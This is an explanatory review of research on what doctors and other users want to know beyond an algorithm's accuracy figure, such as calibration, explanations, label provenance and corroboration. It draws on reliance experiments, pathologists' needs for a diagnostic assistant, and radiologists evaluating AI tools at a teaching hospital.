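# What people want to know beyond accuracy when they judge whether an algorithm's output is reliable

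## What an accuracy figure leaves out

Doctors, loan officers, civil servants and users of search engines increasingly act on the outputs of algorithms. Some of these systems are classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "cancer" and "no cancer", and others, such as chatbots, write answers in prose. Users have to judge how far to rely on an output, and the figure developers most often offer them is accuracy, the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of test cases. Users often say this is not enough. They also ask why the system produced that output, how certain the output is, what data it is based on and whether anything independent confirms it. Researchers have studied these requests and, as a separate question, whether meeting them leads to better decisions.

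Accuracy describes an algorithm's record over many cases. A doctor looking at one scan needs to know the reliability of the output for that scan, meaning how far she can depend on it.

### An average over somebody's test cases

An accuracy figure of 90% is an average over a whole test, and *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) notes that such a figure gives little insight into whether any single prediction is correct. For example, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) built four models that predict whether a speed-dating participant will want to see their date again. On 500 participants held out from training, the models were right 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the time. The researchers then picked forty events on which all four models made the same predictions, 32 of them correct, so someone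 using the 95% model would have received the same advice on those events as someone using the 60% model.

The figure also depends on which cases go into the test. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, recall a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because its training photographs showed wolves in snow. It would have scored well on test photographs with the same pattern. To address this problem, forensic experts who compare voices build a new test for each case. They collect recordings of known speakers made under the conditions of the case, such as a telephone line with similar background noise. They use some of these recordings to adjust the system's scores and the rest to test how well it performs. If they overlook a condition that matters, the test no longer applies to the recording in evidence.

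Developers train and test a system against answers they treat as correct, usually called ground truth. People supply those answers, and where experts dispute them, high accuracy may mean little more than that the system agrees with whoever did the labelling.

An accuracy figure also leaves out what kind of errors a tool makes. Suppose 1,000 people are screened and ten of them are ill. A tool that labels everyone healthy is right about 990 people but misses all ten who are ill. A second tool that catches all ten but wrongly flags ten healthy people is also right about 990. Both tools are 99% accurate, but almost everyone would have a preference between them.

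### What else a person could know

Besides accuracy, people ask for explanations and uncertainty information. An explanation is information about why the system gave a particular output, such as which inputs weighed most. For example, a weather app that forecasts rain for tomorrow might show a band of low pressure moving in from the west. Uncertainty information is any statement of how likely an output is to be wrong, whether as a number, a range or words ("70% chance of rain", "rain likely").

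Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a weather app is well calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days when the app gave a 70% chance of rain. Rechkemmer and Yin point out that the raw confidence scores of machine-learning models can be badly calibrated, and that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues add that little research has compared how well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores affect people's decisions.

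Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. An app that forecast the local average chance of rain every day of the year would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The score has to differ between cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong. In Rechkemmer and Yin's own experiment, which used four models on forty cases, confidence correlated clearly with correctness for one model (0.64) and only weakly for the other three (0.18 to 0.28, none statistically significant).

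Provenance is where an output comes from, which covers the training data, the labels, the sources cited and the maker of the system. For the forecast, it is the weather service that produced it and the measuring stations that supplied the data. Corroboration is support from evidence that does not depend on the system, such as a falling reading on the kitchen barometer. A second app counts as corroboration only if it gets its forecast from a different weather service.

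An explanation, like an accuracy figure, can fail to show that an algorithm's output is reliable. Durán and colleagues discuss a 2016 algorithm by Wu and Zhang that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Its builders could have explained an output by pointing to the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose. Hardly anyone would accept the output on that basis, because no scientific theory connects faces to crime. Durán and colleagues conclude that people need several kinds of grounds for believing an output, including tests under the right conditions, a scientific reason to expect the method to work, and agreement with results from different methods. They also claim, though this is disputed, that people can do without a full explanation if those other grounds are strong, much as they can rely on a weather forecast without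 understanding meteorology.

### When knowing more changes the result

A tool that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right is 90% accurate overall, but its accuracy may differ between kinds of case. It might get 768 of 800 common cases right (96%) but only 132 of 200 rare ones (66%). The overall figure would then be six points too low for a user who knows her case is common and 24 points too high for one who knows hers is rare. It would also drop to 81% in a place where half the cases were of the rare kind, even if the tool didn't change.

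Whether the split is worth knowing depends on the user. The table gives the number of correct decisions out of 1,000 for two people. On both kinds of case, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 60%.

| What the person does | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the tool | 800 | 600 |
| Always follows the tool | 900 | 900 |
| Follows it on common cases only | 928 | 888 |
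| Follows it on rare cases only | 772 | 612 |

If they know only the overall figure, both people do best by following the tool every time. Once the first person learns about the split, she can follow the tool on the common cases and decide the rare ones herself, which gives 768 + 160 = 928 correct answers. The same information doesn't help the second person, because the tool is more accurate than he is even on the rare cases (66% against 60%).

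The value of a piece of information can be put as the best result a person can reach with it minus the best result without it. For the first person that is 28 correct decisions per thousand, and for the second it is zero. Extra information has practical value only if it can change a decision for the better. (People may want it for other reasons, for instance because they have to answer for the decision afterwards.)

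The underlying rule is to go with whichever is more likely to be right in each case, the person or the tool, given what the person knows. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this rule as its benchmark, but with expected payoff instead of the number of correct answers, so that some errors can count more than others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models what happens as people rely more on a tool. The tool has a fixed accuracy κ, while the worker's own chance of being right, p, varies from case to case. When the two disagree, the worker takes the tool's answer if p is at or below a cutoff τ. Raising the cutoff slightly hands over the cases in which p is close to τ, and each of those changes expected accuracy by κ − τ. Accuracy therefore rises with reliance until τ reaches κ, then falls. The first person in the table shows the same pattern. She gets 800 cases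 right when she hands over nothing, 928 when she hands over the 800 common cases, and 900 when she hands over everything.

The calculation assumes that the user can recognise a rare case when it arrives and knows how accurate she is herself. If the person who is right 60% of the time believes he is right 80% of the time, he will use the split to justify overruling the tool on rare cases and end up with 888 correct answers, twelve fewer than if nobody had told him about it. The split becomes valuable to him if he can instead send the rare cases to a specialist who is right on 90% of them, which raises the total to 948.

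### What people do with the figure alone

Yin and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how people respond to a stated accuracy, well before chatbots were widely used. In the first, 1,994 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted the outcome of the forty speed-dating events. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some received no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set.

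People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. A figure of 60% or 70% made little difference compared with no figure. Even at its strongest, stated accuracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often people dropped their own answer for the model's. This fell to 1.4% after the researchers told everyone, halfway through, that the model had been right on 80% of the first twenty tasks. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer had no detectable effect, though this is a poor guide to what a doctor would do with a patient's life at stake.

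Two follow-up experiments varied the performance people observed. In the first, 757 new participants saw a model get either 55% or 100% of the first twenty tasks right. Its stated accuracy, 60% or 90%, still had an effect after the perfect run but no detectable effect after the bad one. In the second, with 1,042 people, those who saw a better run followed the model more, whatever its stated accuracy. The stated accuracy still had an effect even after a bad run, possibly because the two figures were further apart (50% and 90%).

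People can reasonably give weight to a record from actual use, since the test cases behind the stated figure may have been quite different. But twenty cases are very few, and a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will score 70% or worse on about one in five batches of that size.

People also followed the models less than they should have. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, note that Yin's participants ended up agreeing with the model in about 75% of cases when they saw no accuracy figure, and in about 80% when the figure was 90% or 95%. When Rechkemmer and Yin later reused the dating task, their participants were right on their own 54% of the time in the first half and 63% in the second. People with that level of accuracy should almost always follow a model that is right 95% of the time.

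Gaole He and colleagues suspected that people did not understand what an accuracy percentage meant. They asked 281 participants to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second group was also told that the system was 75% accurate, and a third was given that figure and told that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid. The comparisons did not lead people to rely on the system more appropriately, not even those who were poor with numbers. A second study, in which each of 248 participants saw comparisons from different domains, had the same result.

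The researchers think the likely explanation is that participants overrated their own skill, though they leave testing this to further work. In a pilot, twenty people without advice got 43% of the applications right, which is worse than flipping a coin. Like the weaker user in the table, a person in that position most needs to know how accurate they are themselves. The explanation fits the arithmetic, since presenting a system's accuracy more clearly will not help someone who compares it with an inflated estimate of their own.

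Rechkemmer and Yin studied how people respond to a model's overall accuracy when they also see a confidence score for each prediction. Their 1,224 participants saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, with confidence scores that were either all high (0.8 to 1) or all low (0.5 to 0.8). Among those whose model did poorly in the first half, high scores raised people's estimate that a prediction was correct by about 7 percentage points, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The higher stated accuracy changed their estimates by less than 3 points, but made them about 5.5 points more likely to switch to the model's answer when they had at first disagreed. The study was limited because no participant saw both high and low scores from the same model, which is when a confidence score ought to be most useful.

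### Asking, looking, using, judging better

Because belief and behaviour can differ in this way, it helps to separate four steps from information to a better decision. A person asks for the information, looks at it, uses it, and judges better because of it. Interviews and surveys measure the first step, but the other three require experiments.

People can sincerely say they want certain information about an algorithm, but this stated demand can predict little about how they respond to it. In Zanwar's *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023), 61 people, most of them medical students or professionals, judged skin lesions with an algorithm's help. Many expressed concern about the data behind such algorithms. Yet those who had read how the developers built this one, how many cases they used and how often it erred were neither more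 nor less confident in its decisions than those who had read nothing. With about thirty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it is only an illustration. Experiments can also include questionnaires. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to rely on a system after trying it, and distinguishes this from actually accepting its recommendations.

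Revealed demand is what people open, read or pay for when they have the choice. Most experiments on accuracy don't measure it. Yin and colleagues, for example, repeated the stated accuracy next to every prediction, so their results show how the figure affects people who see it, but not whether anyone would have looked for it.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that accuracy figures and explanations can increase reliance, or how often people follow the system, while expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. Either change helps only if it makes reliance more appropriate, meaning that people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

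Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, show that people can become more accurate just by following a system more often, without getting better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. If the stronger person in the table follows the tool on a random half of the cases, she can expect 850 correct decisions. If something persuades her to follow it on all of them, she gets 900 without learning anything about any single case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as compliance and does not count it as appropriate reliance.

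He and colleagues therefore use two measures. The first is how often a person switches to the system's answer when they start out wrong and the system is right. The second is how often a person keeps their own answer when they start out right and the system is wrong. Someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

Even these need careful reading, because the weaker person in the table can do no better on his own than to always follow the system. One of the tests for excessive reliance listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* would count against him too, since he accepts 100% of the suggestions of a tool that is 90% accurate. If he overruled the tool at random 10% of the time, he would pass that test, but his expected score would fall from 900 to 870.

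## Pathologists asked what they need to know about a diagnostic assistant

Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, often ask a colleague for a second opinion on a difficult case. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) studied what pathologists would want to know about an AI assistant before working with it. The Google team interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them prostate cancer predictions from a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples.

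The pathologists wanted to know why the network had made a particular prediction, but they also wanted to know at the outset what the assistant was good and bad at, what medical standards its judgements reflected, and what its developers had designed it to do. An explanation of a single output rarely covers any of these additional questions.

Members of the same team then had to answer these questions for a product, an assistant that grades prostate biopsies (small tissue samples taken with a needle). In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe how they wrote training materials for its users. They group the pathologists' requests under four headings: capabilities and limitations, functionality, medical point of view, and design objective.

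Pathologists grade prostate cancers by severity, from group 1 (the mildest) to group 5, and they often disagree about the grade. The difference between groups 1 and 2 can matter a great deal to a patient, because doctors often monitor a group 1 cancer without treating it.

### Strengths and weaknesses

Pathologists wanted to know how well the assistant performed overall and on the cases they themselves found hard, such as crushed tissue. A pathologist who learns that the assistant does poorly on crushed tissue can grade those slides on her own and use the assistant for the rest.

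She can only do this sensibly if she knows how well she reads crushed tissue, and Cai and colleagues found that pathologists generally did not know this about themselves. The team first offered standard measures such as precision (the share of the system's positive findings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), but pathologists could not use these to decide when to rely on the assistant. They preferred figures that started from their own first impression. If they thought a case was group 2, for example, they wanted to know how likely it was that they had graded it too high, and how likely it was that the model had.

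The engineers had meanwhile begun comparing the model with general pathologists working unaided. The model was especially helpful in telling group 1 from group 2, where it could keep pathologists from grading a cancer too high. The team therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider a group 1 grade from the assistant carefully before settling on group 2. In a survey after the trial, participants named this advice as the most useful part of the materials.

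At first, the team could not answer some of the pathologists' questions. It had paid experts to grade each biopsy, but not to record whether the tissue was crushed or showed some other difficult feature, so nobody could calculate the model's accuracy on those cases. The extra labels were expensive, and the team collected them only after the model had stopped improving and the engineers needed to find its errors.

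### What the system sees

Under "functionality", pathologists asked what information the assistant used, for example whether it had access to the patient's history. A pathologist who learns that it uses only the image knows that its grade doesn't account for the history and that she has to weigh the history herself.

Developers do not always answer this question usefully. When the team asked an engineer on another project to describe a model's inputs, the engineer wrote "images and metadata". When the team then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model did not take in, the engineer explained, among other things, that the model had not learned from how disease progresses over time.

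The grading model had learned to associate visual patterns with labels and had no explicit training in biology, so it could mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, a mistake no pathologist would make. The training materials warned users about such errors, and a few participants said the warning made the errors less startling. A pathologist who has read the warning is less likely to give up on the assistant after one bizarre output, but she might also excuse an error that should have made her suspicious.

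### How strict it is, and by whose standard

A grading system, like a pathologist, can lean towards higher or lower grades in doubtful cases, and an accuracy figure does not show which. Suppose two systems each grade 200 borderline biopsies, of which 100 belong in group 1 and 100 in group 2. One system is lenient and tends towards the lower grade, and the other is strict and tends towards the higher.

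| | Lenient system | Strict system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 biopsies graded correctly | 95 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Group 2 biopsies graded correctly | 65 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| When its grade is group 1, how often it is right | 95 of 130 (73%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| When its grade is group 2, how often it is right | 65 of 70 (93%) | 95 of 130 (73%) |

Both systems are 80% accurate, but a group 2 grade is much stronger evidence from the lenient system than from the strict one. A pathologist who knows that her assistant is strict would recheck a borderline slide it graded group 2 and be more willing to accept a group 1 grade.

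The table is based on the assumption that every biopsy has a correct grade. Where experts disagree, the grade treated as correct depends on who labelled the data, and what looks like an error may be a difference in standards, so pathologists also asked who had supplied the ground truth. In the trial of the assistant, specialists in urological pathology labelled the data, and many participants said it was important to know this. One wrote that without this background they might have been "more apt to ignore the model for my own initial impression". A pathologist who respects those specialists has more reason to reconsider when the assistant's grade differs from hers than she would if general pathologists like herself had labelled the data.

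The pathologists interviewed for *Hello AI* compared all this to what they know about their colleagues. When they seek a second opinion, they have an idea of the colleague's medical perspective and standards, and how these fit with their own diagnostic habits. A high grade is stronger evidence when it comes from a colleague who usually grades low. Doctors presumably learn these things over years of shared cases. Nobody has that experience with a new piece of software, so the pathologists wanted the equivalent information in writing.

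The comparison with a human colleague has limits. An algorithm can make unfamiliar mistakes, such as half a cancerous gland, whereas a colleague's are mostly familiar. Knowing a partner's strengths also doesn't guarantee that people act on that knowledge. Another team taught people when to rely on an AI, but could not explain why some of them still went against what they had learned. Cai made the comparison with human collaborators when commenting on that team's work in an Engineers Ireland article on when to trust an AI assistant's predictions.

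### What the developers optimised

Developers have to choose which errors to avoid most. A system that flags every suspicious patch will miss few tumours but raise many false alarms. Pathologists told the team that they minded missed tumours far more, because they could see and dismiss a false alarm, but nothing would draw their attention to a missed tumour. The team therefore adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours, even if it raised more false alarms. A pathologist who knows this can expect some false alarms and take an unmarked area as somewhat reassuring. If the developers had aimed to keep false alarms down, she would need to search the unmarked areas as carefully as she would without the assistant.

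The preference did not apply to every kind of error. Some pathologists were particularly alarmed that the assistant might wrongly report the most severe pattern of cancer, because of how that would affect the patient's treatment.

They also asked whether the developers had built the assistant to work alone or with a doctor. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) describes tools that only highlight low-level clues, such as tumour cells on the slide. The pathologist has to combine these clues into a diagnosis herself, and would be mistaken to read the highlighting as a diagnosis.

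### Whether the information helped

Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues used the training materials in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (2020), a trial in which 20 pathologists graded 240 prostate biopsies with and without the assistant. The pathologists read the materials beforehand and received a short summary in each of the eight weeks of reviewing. They agreed with the specialists more often when they had the assistant.

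Seventeen of them completed the survey afterwards. Nine brought up the advice about groups 1 and 2, and eight did not. Cai and colleagues compared the two sets of people:

| | Recalled the advice | Did not recall it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 71% | 69% |
| Accuracy with the assistant | 78% | 72% |

The two sets of pathologists performed about equally well without the assistant, so better pathologists having better memories does not fully explain the gap with it. The gap is still weak evidence that the advice worked. The team thought of the comparison only after the trial, and warns that it cannot establish a cause. People who paid closer attention to the assistant might have both remembered the advice and used the tool better. Every participant received the materials, so there was no comparison group without them. Accuracy in this trial also meant agreement with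 the specialists, so part of any gain may be general pathologists adopting the specialists' standard.

### Requests from people deciding whether to adopt

More recently, Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues (2025) studied the decision to adopt a tool, which comes before first use, in *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications*. They collected proposals from 19 papers and then interviewed 14 people in Europe and Australia about AI for medical imaging. Five were potential medical users (four radiologists and a physicist) and the other nine researched or developed AI, so the study is only partly evidence of what physicians want.

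Several requests in the study match those of the pathologists. The study's account of transparency includes a system's training data, and one AI expert said that people would trust algorithms more if developers could be open about where the algorithms were going to fail. Some interviewees also compared algorithms with colleagues, but they argued that explanations matter less than people suppose, because doctors already rely on a colleague's recommendation without knowing exactly how the colleague arrived at it. This is broadly consistent with the pathologists' view, since their trust in a colleague rested on knowing that colleague's standards.

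Other requests were new. One radiologist wanted corroboration from studies that large companies had not commissioned. Radiologists also wanted to know whether a tool would save time or money, and one said that a hospital would not change its investment decisions without proof of benefits such as shorter patient stays. Hennrich and colleagues also include an alert for predictions that are likely to be unreliable, though they took that proposal from the literature. These differences probably have more to do with the decision at hand than with the years between the studies. Someone deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know if it is worth the money, while a pathologist already using it needs to know how to interpret a group 2 result.

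Hennrich and colleagues do not include strictness among their eleven measures. Most of their interviewees did not read images for a living, and perhaps strictness comes to mind more readily for people who have argued with a colleague over a borderline slide.

Language models can now write explanations on request, but doctors may not agree on which ones are good. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists and three clinicians scored explanatory texts that several models had written in Japanese. Between a quarter and a third of the scores were 4 or 5, meaning that the text was potentially useful with little or no revision. Agreement between individual raters was low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none, the best result for any model was 0.14 among the pathologists and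 0.23 among the clinicians. This may be partly because the texts were similar in quality, which left few differences for raters to agree on. Still, a developer who asks one or two doctors whether an explanation is helpful will learn little about what the next doctor will think. The doctors were not asked what else they wanted to know, so the study cannot confirm or contradict the pathologists' list.

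### How much the interviews can show

Twenty-one people is a small sample, and later studies of the same question are no larger. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*. Samples of this size give almost no information about how common a need is. If ten of 21 pathologists had asked about strictness, the share among all pathologists could plausibly be from about 28% to 68%.

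The usual reply is that such interviews are meant to find out what kinds of need exist, while surveys measure how common they are. Hennrich and colleagues similarly say that quantitative studies of adoption measure factors defined in advance and can overlook what shapes physicians' decisions in practice. A simple calculation supports using interviews this way. If one pathologist in ten has a certain need and would mention it when interviewed, the chance that it comes up at least once in 21 interviews is 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%, provided the interviewees are a fair sample of the profession. With only five interviewees, the number of potential medical users in the 2025 study, the chance is 41%.

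The reply doesn't address how interviews encourage requests. A pathologist who is asked what she would like to know will probably think of something, since asking takes no effort. To find out which answers she would read on a busy day, researchers have to observe daily practice, as some have done with radiologists.

The pathologists in the 2019 study were also new to the assistant, and people may not discover what they need to know until they have worked with a tool for a while. One participant in the later trial found the training materials hard to absorb without seeing the assistant in use, and another thought they should have reread them after a couple of weeks. Early interviews can also identify a need without showing how to meet it. The pathologists had asked about strengths and weaknesses, but the team didn't discover that performance figures were a poor answer until it tried to write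 the materials.

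## A hospital that checked where the tools' right answers came from

In 2019 researchers spent most of a year watching radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Unlike the pathologists, who only listed what they wanted to know about a future assistant, the busy doctors at Urbanside spent working hours finding out how developers had decided which answers counted as correct, and they acted on some of what they learned.

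Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers who were deciding whether the hospital should adopt five AI tools. The managers were qualified radiologists, and most still read scans daily or weekly. Between January and November, the researchers conducted 22 interviews and sat in on 31 meetings, where managers debated the tools for one to two hours at a time.

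### Five tools with good scores

One tool outlined brain tumours on MRI scans so doctors could measure their volume. Another estimated the age of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors manage growth disorders. Two assessed possible breast cancers, one on mammograms and the other on ultrasound images. The fifth sorted chest X-rays so radiologists could read the urgent ones first.

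Most of the developers reported performance as the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the brain tool, the figure instead measured how closely its outlines overlapped with an expert's. Radiologists have used AUC for decades to judge imaging equipment, and the managers treated a figure near 1 as a sign of quality.

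The managers also asked early on who had supplied the ground-truth labels. One said she would trust the bone-age tool more if its labels came from paediatric radiologists who had read thousands of such X-rays rather than from newly trained students. At that stage they looked mainly at the labellers' qualifications and experience. Satisfied with what they had read, they tested each tool on the hospital's own cases and compared the results with labels from their own experts.

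| Tool | Developers' score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain tumour | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | One of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Taken further |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Taken further |
| Chest X-ray | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Two senior chest radiologists | Taken further |
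| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | One breast radiologist | Left unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist; biopsies or three-month follow-up for some cases | Left unclear |

All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. One manager complained that the brain tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it". Lebovitz and colleagues do not publish the trial scores, so readers cannot tell how large the drop was. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for business readers, says only that "several" of the tools did extremely poorly.

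### How a tool can score well against weak labels

Because the results were disappointing, the managers asked how the labellers had worked, as well as who they were. Both matter because developers use the labels to build and test this kind of tool.

Developers start with a collection of images and need an answer for each. For a mammogram, the best answer comes from a biopsy or from following the patient for years, but most women never have a biopsy and long follow-up is expensive. Many developers therefore ask radiologists for an opinion. They may show the radiologists only the image that the tool will receive, although in practice a radiologist would also look at the patient's earlier mammograms and medical history, and might order an ultrasound. A label made this way doesn't reflect that extra information.

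The tool then learns to reproduce the labels. If the labellers' mistakes follow a pattern, the tool learns the mistakes too. Finally, the developers test it on held-back images labelled by the same procedure, so when the tool repeats a labeller's mistake, the test counts it as correct.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram, and a panel of radiologists labels each image "cancer" or "no cancer" without seeing earlier images. The panel is wrong about 80 women, often because the radiologists are alarmed by a patch that has looked the same for years. A tool trained on labels like these repeats 70 of those mistakes and makes 30 others. A hospital radiologist who can see the earlier images is wrong about 30 women, 20 of whom the panel also got wrong.

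| | Agrees with the panel's labels | Is right about the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Hospital radiologist | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |

The developers could honestly report that the tool beat the radiologist by three percentage points, even though it is seven points worse at telling whether a woman has cancer. If the hospital then tested the tool against its own radiologist's readings, the tool's score would fall from 96% to between 89% and 93%, depending on how many mistakes the two share.

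Something like this may have happened with the mammogram tool. The managers discovered that the developers had the radiologists in their study work without earlier images, so that people and software would have the same information. One manager called this "not even close to real practice". According to Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists regard failing to check earlier images as malpractice.

The two published accounts differ on what was wrong. According to the 2023 article, the developers used the panel's opinions on single mammograms as labels, then announced that the tool had outperformed every expert. The 2021 paper lists biopsy results as the labels for what appears to be the same tool. If the labels were biopsy results, the tool's score of 0.93 was fairly sound, but the hospital would still have good reason to doubt that the tool was better than its doctors, because the radiologists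 were tested without information they normally use.

### The managers' own labels

A poor result in the hospital's trial did not prove that a tool was wrong. For the two breast cancer tools, the managers had mostly used one radiologist's opinion as the correct answer, which is weaker evidence than the biopsies listed for the developers' tests. Image quality may also have hurt the tools' results, since everyday scans are messier than the clean, research-grade scans the brain tool's developers had worked with.

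When the managers projected one of their own brain tumour labels onto a screen, they noticed patchy areas and began to debate how each of them would have drawn it. Neuroradiologists use several standards for outlining tumours, and these give different results. Doctors also use different atlases to judge bone age, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on a second reading. "I have no idea how good we are," said the manager who had wanted experienced labellers. Like the pathologists who did not know how well they read crushed tissue, she had no measure of her own performance to compare with the tool's.

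Lebovitz and colleagues think explanations of the tools' outputs could help managers notice when a tool handles similar images inconsistently, but not when the labels are wrong. For example, a map of the hand might show that the bone-age tool gave most weight to the wrist, but not whether the radiologists who supplied the ages had been right.

If the table in the 2021 paper is correct, the managers took three tools further even after learning that these had the weakest labels, based on expert opinion alone, and left in doubt the two whose labels were closest to what had actually happened to patients.

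The managers' reasons had more to do with how the hospital would use each tool and what it would replace. They had no agreed standard for measuring brain tumours and thought so little of their current method that, as one put it, "almost anything would be an improvement". The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases. An error about breast cancer could be far more serious, and the managers saw no clear benefit that would justify the risk. The ultrasound tool also took extra time because a doctor had to draw a box around each suspicious area in two views.

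Still, the inquiry changed some decisions. The managers decided that the chest tool should count an enlarged heart as normal, which changed how many X-rays moved up the queue. They could do this only because they had looked at what the labels meant. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, after learning how the mammogram tool's developers had tested it, the managers decided to work with the hospital's data scientists on a new tool with better labels. Developing a new tool takes substantial work, so this decision is much stronger evidence of demand for information about where labels come from than an answer in an interview.

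This evidence is limited to managers whose job included evaluating tools and who had the expertise to recognise a bad label. They also looked closely at how the labels had been made only after the trials had gone badly, and might not have done so if the tools had performed well.

### When the tool and the doctor disagreed

The same team also watched radiologists use AI in their daily work, for more than 500 hours over ten months from January 2019 (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*). They followed 40 radiologists through over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews, most of them short conversations during work. The radiologists belonged to three groups: one diagnosed lung cancer, one diagnosed breast cancer and one assessed bone age.

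In each group, the radiologist first formed her own opinion and then looked at the tool's result. The lung and breast tools marked places on the image, and the bone-age tool gave an age, but none of them gave reasons. In most of the cases the researchers saw, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion, and in all three groups this left radiologists less certain. They wondered why a tool had marked one spot but not another that looked identical.

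Only the lung group regularly investigated these disagreements and changed its conclusions as a result. Lung radiologists look for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans, which show the chest as a series of thin slices. When the tool marked a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot was part of a blood vessel, changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist did this for three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another quickly recognised two marks as normal bone and became more confident in his original view.

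These radiologists never found out why the tool had marked a spot, but they got corroboration by examining the scans themselves. A CT scan can contain hundreds of small white circles, most of them harmless, so a nodule is easy to overlook. Checking one marked location is much less work than searching the whole lung again, so the tool was useful even when many of its marks were wrong.

The lung radiologists also made an extra effort to get the tool's results. When a technical fault kept the results from loading, one radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and set the case aside while she waited. She wrote her report without the tool only after learning that the service was down.

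The breast radiologists each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. At that rate, one extra minute per patient would add about an hour and forty minutes to the day. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. Years of use had taught them that it flagged many harmless flecks of calcium. (This was a commercial product the hospital had bought years earlier, and not the mammogram tool in the managers' trial.)

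The marks also did little to help the breast radiologists with their hardest question, whether an abnormality they had already found was malignant. They didn't feel they could cancel a biopsy just because the tool had left a suspicious area unmarked. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who examined the new images judged it benign. The patient might have avoided the extra visit if the first radiologist had given weight to the missing mark, but one case is not enough to show that relying on missing marks would be safe.

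Assessing bone age had been the most straightforward of the three tasks. Radiologists compared a child's X-ray with a textbook containing one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave results such as "11 years 8 months", which was more precise than the textbook allowed, and it roughly agreed with the radiologist in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, the radiologist could only look again at the same X-ray and book, which rarely changed her mind. One radiologist estimated a child's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool's result was nearly 10. She tried to work out why they differed, found nothing new, and kept her answer.

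An explanation might have helped this group more than the others. The radiologists suspected that the tool relied on the wrist bones, which some of them weighted less than the fingers. Developers could have produced a map showing which parts of the hand mattered most to each result, but the hospital's version of the tool did not include one. A radiologist who saw that a result depended on the wrist would have had a specific reason to discount it, though she might not have looked at the map or judged better with it.

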